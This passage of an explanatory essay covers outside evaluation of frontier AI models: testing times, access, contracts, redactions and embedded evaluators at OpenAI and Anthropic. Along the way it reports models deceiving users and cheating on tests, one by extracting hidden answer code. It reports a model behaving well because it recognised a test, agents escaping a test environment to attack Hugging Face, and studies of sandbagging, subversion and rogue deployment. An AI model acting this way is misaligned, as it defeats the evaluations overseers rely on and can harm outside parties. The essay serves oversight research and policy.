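Other outsiders tested o3. Apollo Research found that it sometimes deceived users, but thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave it 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, seven of the 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute tested those too, along with chemistry, autonomy and an early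 version of the safeguards. OpenAI's system card summarises the work of METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs but gives no results from either government institute.

### GPT-5 and the longest documented test

Outside testers seem to have had the most time with GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and published its report when the model came out on 7 August. The evaluation took three weeks. The four weeks between first access and release match the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access for the whole period.

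The extra information OpenAI gave outside testers may have helped them as much as the extra time. They received early checkpoints and selected internal results. Those testing cyber and biological risks could try the model with and without its safety mitigations, and several groups could read its raw chain of thought.

METR used that access to address the problem it had had with o3, by having an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and identify many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR had to trust those answers, though a company would find a false written answer harder to explain away than silence.

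Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 for several weeks with more than 70 experts. Most evaluators can't mount an effort that large, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its testing is hardly an independent check.

Three months later, METR had two weeks of access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to become dangerous by automating AI research or by replicating on their own, so it mainly had to check that the new model was only a modest improvement. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and found no change in the model's design or training that would alter the risk. This approach is a sensible use of two weeks, but it works only as long as each new model is a small step from one that evaluators have examined more thoroughly.

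### Shorter tests in 2026

Outside testers had little time with Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. The UK institute had three working days, and CAISI had a one-week window. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

Apollo deserves credit for declining. It could have run its existing tests and let Anthropic publish the scores, which many readers would have taken as an endorsement. Anthropic disclosed the refusal in its system card.

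Government testers had only slightly more time with Anthropic's two previous models on miclchen's list. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while CAISI had a week, including two or three days of red-teaming. The UK institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice". SecureBio had a similarly short time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, testing two checkpoints over eight days.

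METR had much broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than ARC Evals had to GPT-4. METR (2026) reports having the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about the company's risks. OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its most extensive evaluation period yet, but METR's report does not give the length of METR's part of the testing.

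METR could not reliably measure Sol's time horizon because the model cheated too much. Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), but left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

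METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own tests provided little evidence for it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

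METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed bad behaviour in its internal use of the model and told METR about it. METR thought a company able to catch this would probably catch worse tendencies too. But this reasoning only works if the misbehaviour is easy to see. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It didn't think an evaluator could determine whether they had through ordinary pre-deployment tests, which don't include deep access to a developer's internal systems.

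The table below lists the main cases. "Not disclosed" means that the information does not appear in public accounts of the test, and the limits are those that the evaluators or developers acknowledged.

| Model | Outside testers | Version | Time | Limits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | ARC Evals | Several early versions | Not disclosed | No final version or fine-tuning | Ineffective at replicating on its own |
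| Claude (2023) | ARC Evals | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Too little access for a proper evaluation | Informal pilot only |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Academic, civil-society and commercial groups | February checkpoint, with adjustable filters | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access only | Summary in Google's technical report |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | Pre-release version | 6 days | No firm upper limit on capability | No better than the best public model METR had tested |
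| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | US and UK institutes | Pre-release version | "Limited period" | Time and resources; UK biology results unpublished | Close to earlier models on some tests, better on others |
| o1 (December 2024) | US and UK institutes | Version with faulty tool use | "Limited period" | As above, plus the tool faults | On par with earlier models, better at cryptography |
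| o3 (April 2025) | METR | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Simple scaffolds; only some internal results | Time horizon of about 1.5 hours; some cheating |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Pre-release checkpoints, with reasoning | 3 weeks | Only selected internal results | Probably not underperforming on purpose |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Pre-release checkpoint | 2 weeks | Relied partly on the GPT-5 evaluation | Low-risk improvement on GPT-5 |
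| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK institute, CAISI, Apollo | Two checkpoints for Apollo | 3 working days (UK); 1 week (US) | No time for Apollo to build new experiments | No formal assessment from Apollo |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final and "railfree" versions, with reasoning | Not disclosed | Cheating spoiled the main measurement | Below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement |

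Evaluators see more of OpenAI's models than they did in 2023, but the time they get for testing shows no similar trend. The longest documented test dates from the summer of 2025, and several later ones lasted about a week or less.

### Which developers take part

Most of this history concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have most often named their testers and published something about the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports up to September 2026, of which METR wrote 12 in partnership with a developer. Seven of those 12 cover only OpenAI models, three cover only Anthropic models, and two cover both.

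METR published no evaluation report on an Anthropic model between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In those months it still published several reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to its *Updates*. METR was moving from testing individual models towards examining how the company handles them, so a count of model reports understates the outside scrutiny Anthropic received.

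It is less clear how Google, Meta and xAI have shared models before release. None of their models appears on METR's list, though Google did describe the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google and Meta both gave METR access to internal models for its risk report in early 2026, and METR says xAI has given it access to models and free use of them. This cooperation helps METR's research, but the public can't tell from it whether anyone outside the company tested a particular model before release. Neither Meta nor xAI has an entry in miclchen's list of testing times, but that list includes only tests with a disclosed length, so their models may have been tested without the length being disclosed.

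The remaining three METR reports cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download the weights, so METR didn't need the developers' permission to test the models or publish the results. But METR tested them after their release, when its findings could no longer affect the decision to release them, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Unwilling developers or too few evaluators

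People who have worked both for developers and for outside testers disagree about why outsiders haven't done more. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman has written that the most urgent safety issue his company can't directly address is the need for respected outside organisations that can judge developers competently. On this view, a developer could offer access now and find few outsiders qualified to use it.

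A METR staff member acknowledged in an online exchange with an Anthropic employee that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading developer at short notice, which was "understandably annoying for labs". METR also didn't want to discourage competing evaluators by appearing to meet all the demand itself. But the staff member thought it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic was eager for more outside oversight and had nobody to provide it. In the staff member's view, developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity or expertise.

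The METR employee argued that a shortage of staff doesn't explain why developers were slow to arrange work that needs little labour from an evaluator, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good evaluation practice, or sending one person to observe the company's work. For full evaluations, METR expected to take the blame publicly if a developer had done its part and METR was too busy. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic could commit to sharing models with METR before release and let METR publish its findings.

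Some developers doubt that outside evaluations are worth the trouble. One employee of a leading developer reportedly said that external evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at getting the most out of its own models. That is plausible, since the company's engineers know the model and have had longer to work with it. This is a reason to give evaluators more help and an earlier start, but it doesn't make the company's own assessment more independent.

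The later record mostly supports METR's side. Even the well-staffed UK institute got only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and more evaluators would not have made that window longer. METR's own resources have also grown, with about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 is more ambiguous, because an evaluator with better tests ready might have been able to assess the model in the time available. But new models often need new tests, and even a large team would struggle to design and check them in a few days.

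By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both let outsiders test many of their major releases, but they were less willing to let those tests delay a launch. Developers often finish a model shortly before they release it, so an evaluator that waits for a nearly final version will be short of time.

The person who described the early trouble with Claude proposed that once at least ten people inside a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. Evaluators could then start building their tests weeks or months earlier and check the final version when it arrived. The same person thought this would take little technical work, since after the initial setup, granting access is not much more than clicking a button. The developer would still have to trust the evaluator not to leak anything or damage the developer's reputation without good cause, at a time when the model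 was still a closely guarded secret.

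## What evaluators may publish

Developers settle most concerns about publication by contract. Before seeing an unreleased model, an evaluator agrees to what it will keep secret and who must approve what it writes. Readers seldom see the contract, although they need to know its terms to judge how far to trust a published finding.

### How contracts control disclosure

A non-disclosure agreement bars the evaluator from sharing the developer's confidential information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator cannot publish such information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask the firms they work with to accept such terms.

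If a non-disclosure agreement is the only arrangement about publication, readers can't infer anything from an evaluator's silence, because the evaluator may have found no danger, found something alarming, or never tested the model. Under the terms of the GPT-4 and Claude pilots, described in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, only the company would have received a serious warning, and it could then have decided how to respond.

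An approval right lets the developer block an entire report. OpenAI had this right over METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of an approved report can usually assume that the evaluator stands by it, but can't tell what the developer blocked. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, seven of them reassuring, and the developer blocks two of the other three. Readers then see seven reassuring reports and one that isn't. Each report may be accurate, but together they make the developer's models look safer than all ten would.

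An approval right can also change reports that the developer never blocks, because evaluators may leave out statements they expect the developer to object to. Announcing each assessment when it begins would help with outright vetoes, since readers would notice if no report followed, but it would not help with these omissions.

Redaction, the removal of passages at the developer's request before publication, is a narrower power. A contract can limit it to certain kinds of information, such as training methods or security arrangements. Redactions are less likely to mislead readers if they are marked. Readers who see a marked gap in a section on training data at least know what the missing passage was about. An unmarked cut can change the meaning of the words around it. If an evaluator writes that a model failed 12 tasks and that its tools broke during seven of them, and the developer removes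 the second half, the remaining statement is true but badly misleading, because readers can't tell that broken tools may have caused some of the failures.

METR's GPT-5 report had redactions, which Sato, a METR employee, later listed in an online comment. They covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of the assurance checklist, and some background on the interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they know what kinds of material were removed.

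Sometimes the only public account of an outside test is a summary in the developer's system card. The developer chooses what to include, and readers can't tell whether the evaluator would have described the test the same way. The summary may omit the results, as OpenAI's did for the government institutes' tests of o3.

Researchers have proposed standards for fuller reporting. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of context to report: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the resources the auditor could use, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, including how the results informed decisions. ISED, a Canadian government department, has published similar principles in *What information should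 AI evaluators share?*, intended to let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits. A system card that followed these standards would be much more useful, though the developer would still write it.

A contract can combine several of these controls, and developers don't treat all evaluators alike. In October 2026 Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish, while it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. But two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions.

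### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how these controls work in practice. In a risk report, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR then critiques that argument, which is a smaller job than assessing the danger from scratch.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model acting on its own could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might do this, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

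On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft and its proposed redactions. It also shared a critique by its own staff, raw samples from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy. METR needed, and got, permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen in an early checkpoint, which suggests that confidentiality terms can keep evaluators from sharing findings with each other.

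METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. METR could not publish the answers. In one of them, Anthropic had first said that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, which matters because such pressure may teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

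Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the result balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each gap in the text. METR accepted Anthropic's reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought publishing the missing details would have brought little benefit or done harm.

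Some of the hidden information mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had estimated the growth in "effective compute" between models. Effective compute is the computation a model would have needed to reach its performance if algorithms had stayed the same. METR used this estimate to judge whether Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than its predecessor. It also relied on redacted details when it agreed that the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public version mentions that Anthropic shared the estimate, but it omits the number, which METR could not directly verify. Readers who accept the conclusion about Opus 4.1 are therefore relying on METR's reading of information that METR largely took on trust from Anthropic.

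METR agreed that the risk was low, with reservations about some of the arguments. Anthropic had a right to review the text before publication and changed nothing. According to METR, the two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had little reason to dislike METR's conclusion, so this case doesn't show whether such an understanding would hold when a company does.

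In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text and other materials. It published separate reviews of two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March, and recommended reading the review of the earlier one. Readers could therefore see the criticisms METR made before Anthropic revised its text. That was an improvement on 2025, when METR's draft review listed six significant issues and the published review listed three.

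METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that Opus 4.6 had behaved well in Anthropic's alignment assessment, a test for unintended aims and behaviour, partly because the model recognised the test. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This was reasonable evidence in March, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model in early February.

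In its sharpest criticism, in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

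For this review METR used additional non-public material from Anthropic, and some it had kept from a previous review. But it based its view of the risk largely on evidence outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

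If the public had learned about this review only from a system card, Anthropic could have accurately written that METR agreed the risk was very low, and readers would have missed the more useful finding that the company had relied on poor evidence to reach its conclusion. The next model might be dangerous enough for poor evidence to matter. Anthropic deserves some credit for working with a reviewer that published this criticism, and METR expected the company to revise the section in response.

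### Four companies in one report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR gathered evidence about each company between 16 February and 16 March and wrote each one a private report. It wrote the public report after the companies had decided what it could disclose.

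None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR did not tie the report to any model's release and intends to repeat the exercise periodically. This schedule removes the pressure of a launch date and lets evaluators consider models that a company uses internally but may never sell.

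Any company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether another dropped out. A company that expected to look bad would have had the strongest reason to leave.

METR stated that its report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that judging importance was subjective, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. Because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided drawing attention to differences between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report is therefore decent evidence about the four companies as a group, but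 its lack of comparisons is not evidence that they were equally safe.

METR was under similar pressure that summer when it investigated OpenAI with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. According to Reuters, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and cut.

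METR is unusually candid about this, which makes its reports more credible. Its account is also good evidence that even when an evaluator has full rights over a text, the hope of being invited back can affect what it writes.

### METR's disclosure rules

In September 2026, evaluators published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. METR published a more detailed proposal on 14 October. Developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to the summary of the proposal in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the disclosure rules, a published assessment should state its scope, the access the evaluators had, what the developer redacted,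 and whether any conclusion depends on redacted evidence.

The effect of these rules is easiest to see in an invented example. An evaluator tests a model called Heron and publishes this:

> We tested Heron on 50 simulated company networks, and it broke into two. We conclude that Heron would give a moderately skilled attacker little help.

A reader will naturally assume that the conclusion comes from the 50 tests. Now suppose that the evaluator publishes the same three sentences with a notice:

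> We tested only Heron's ability to attack networks. We did not test whether it can write malicious software or deceive employees. We had nine working days with a helpful-only model and its chain of thought, but we could not fine-tune it. The developer had no right to block this report, but it removed two passages, one about its training data and one about its own tests. Our conclusion relies on the second passage, in which the developer reported that fine-tuning did not improve Heron's score. We could not check this.

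The test results are the same, but the conclusion now looks weaker because the evaluator couldn't fine-tune Heron and relied on the developer's word for what fine-tuning would do. The reader still doesn't know what the developer's tests involved, but can now ask the developer to publish those results or let the evaluator do the fine-tuning itself. If the notice had said that the conclusion would stand without the redacted passages, the reader could have judged the conclusion on the published evidence.

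Anyone who has read the notice should also know not to cite the original report as evidence that Heron can't write malicious software. Because the developer had no veto, readers need not wonder whether the report was published only because it was favourable.

Within a week of METR's proposal, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published such a notice in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosing that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions during the publication review. But they based their review, which they called "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

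That notice shows why a report needs to state what access the evaluator had as well as whether the developer made redactions. An evaluator who has seen one document has much less that could be redacted than one who has spent months with company data.

Evaluators can't say in a notice that a developer withheld something if they don't know it exists. METR tried to address this in its checklist for Anthropic by asking the company to confirm that METR had all the information essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities. A company could still answer wrongly, or honestly overlook something. If the developer has approval rights over the notice as well as the report, it could also remove the sentence that tells readers about its redactions, so the rules only work if the evaluator can publish the notice without the developer's consent.

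### The case for redaction

Developers give three main reasons for keeping some evidence private. The first is the risk of misuse. If an evaluator finds that a model can help with a biological weapon, the transcripts may also help someone build one. Readers need to know that the model gave dangerous help, and perhaps how often and to whom, but they rarely need the instructions. Few people on either side dispute these redactions.

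Some evaluators look for weaknesses in a company's internal monitoring, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI. Publishing every weakness before the company has fixed it would help attackers. This is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker reason to keep the details secret permanently, since they become less dangerous once the company has fixed the problem.

The third reason, trade secrets, causes most of the problems. Anthropic cites details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If a public report is detailed enough, a competitor could copy training methods from it, however well the evaluator protects its own files. The concern is legitimate, and METR agreed in 2025 that the details Anthropic removed could plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors.

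The facts competitors want are often the ones readers need to judge the risk. The 2025 review contains two examples. The growth in effective compute was commercially sensitive, but it was also part of the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models. The way Anthropic trained the model's chain of thought was a technical detail, but it also affected how far anyone could trust that chain of thought as a sign of the model's intentions.

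One option is to let a trusted evaluator see the evidence and report a conclusion, much as a financial auditor does. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this can work yet. Cotra argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider can verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. On this view, safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgment of a few people.

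I find this persuasive when experts would read the evidence differently. In the May 2026 review, for example, Anthropic thought its survey supported a finding of very low risk, but METR thought the survey was weak evidence. Because METR could publish its objections to the sample and the questions, other researchers could judge who was right. If Anthropic had redacted the survey and METR could have published only its verdict, those researchers would have had no way to choose between the two opinions.

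The argument is less persuasive for details that nobody outside the company needs, and many disputes could probably be settled by compromise. A developer that won't disclose its exact computing figures could publish a range or an upper limit on the increase. Anthropic's public report in 2025 said only that the company had given METR an estimate, so readers could not tell whether the increase was small or just smaller than METR had feared. A range would have told them more, but Anthropic would have had to give up some secrecy.

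Evaluators are poorly placed to object when a redaction goes too far. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The terms agreed in autumn 2026 give some evaluators more room to object. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions and that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But large redactions remain possible under such terms. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed in November 2026 that its public report left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk at Anthropic.

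## Evaluators working inside the companies

An evaluator who tests a finished model shortly before its release can't see how the company trained it or what the model did when employees used it. In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither incident started with a customer.

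A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm of this kind, and it reveals little about causes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 programming tasks, and on 300 of them the model gets full marks by tampering with the scoring program. An evaluator then gives the finished model 200 tasks and sees no tampering. The model may have stopped tampering, or the 200 tasks may not have made it easy. An evaluator with the training records could find the 300 cases, see how strongly training had rewarded them and ask the engineers whether they had noticed. METR has proposed investigating incidents with this sort of evidence, by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

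Researchers also doubt how far test results apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable when evaluators test several agents together rather than one model. Evaluators inside a company will still have to run some of these imperfect tests, but they may also see records of what the model did in ordinary use.

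OpenAI tried out this way of working from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system it uses to monitor its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what it redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

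METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in their data and didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit, according to Reuters. If they had left after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records. This is a good argument for longer visits, because evaluators often can't tell what is missing until they have worked with the material for a while.

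### The pledges of September 2026

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. These embedded evaluators, as the industry calls them, would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei also wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

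Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because a salesperson at an AI company presumably sees much less than an engineer who trains models. In October, METR suggested a more useful standard. Evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models would have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

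On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. Another is that the company and the assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Both are normal conditions for a security test, but an employee who finds something odd can usually investigate it without renegotiating a contract. OpenAI was therefore already describing something narrower than Altman's phrase suggested.

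At the end of the month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, in which they pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

### Negotiations over editorial control

Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, less than a month after the pledges. They feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals, according to the two unnamed people who described the talks to Reuters.

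According to one of the two, the measures under discussion to prevent this were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would protect trade secrets, but employees would probably speak less freely in front of them. A ban on working at two companies could also harm a small field. METR later reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company adopted such a ban, it presumably covers individuals and not whole organisations. METR would then need separate teams, and neither team could easily compare the companies from experience.

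Both companies disputed the account, though neither denied all of it. Anthropic objected that it didn't fit "all" of its discussions, so it may have fit some. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports but still intended to redact confidential information, which can allow a company to remove a lot.

One person familiar with Anthropic's talks with some evaluators said the company's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Reuters published its account the following week, so the change can't have been a response to the article, though Reuters may already have been asking questions.

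### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still make redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

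METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Its six staff members at Anthropic have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risk of models pursuing unintended aims. This matters because newcomers with access to internal systems may still not know which documents to look for.

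Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters describes the same three categories as material that METR can't see. Both accounts may be right, since METR's staff could learn about a model's architecture by accident and then have to leave it out of a report.

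The exclusions for customer data and legal advice are easy to defend. The exclusion for architecture is more debatable, because a design change could affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in the written chain of thought, where evaluators look for signs of deception. METR can at least disclose such limits, and it has said that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to Reuters.

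SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. A trial period makes sense because Anthropic needs to know that a new partner can keep secrets. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to review the chapter leniently, since Anthropic will decide whether to promote it.

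In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

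### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilot assessors. Each has its own assignment and terms.

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion, and whether its safeguards would notice. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

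- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

An outside evaluator with only the finished model could make a reasonable attempt at checking the claim about evaluations and learn something about detection from the model's chain of thought. But nobody can properly check the claims about training and internal use without OpenAI's records. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviours flagged by its monitoring systems. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent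 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

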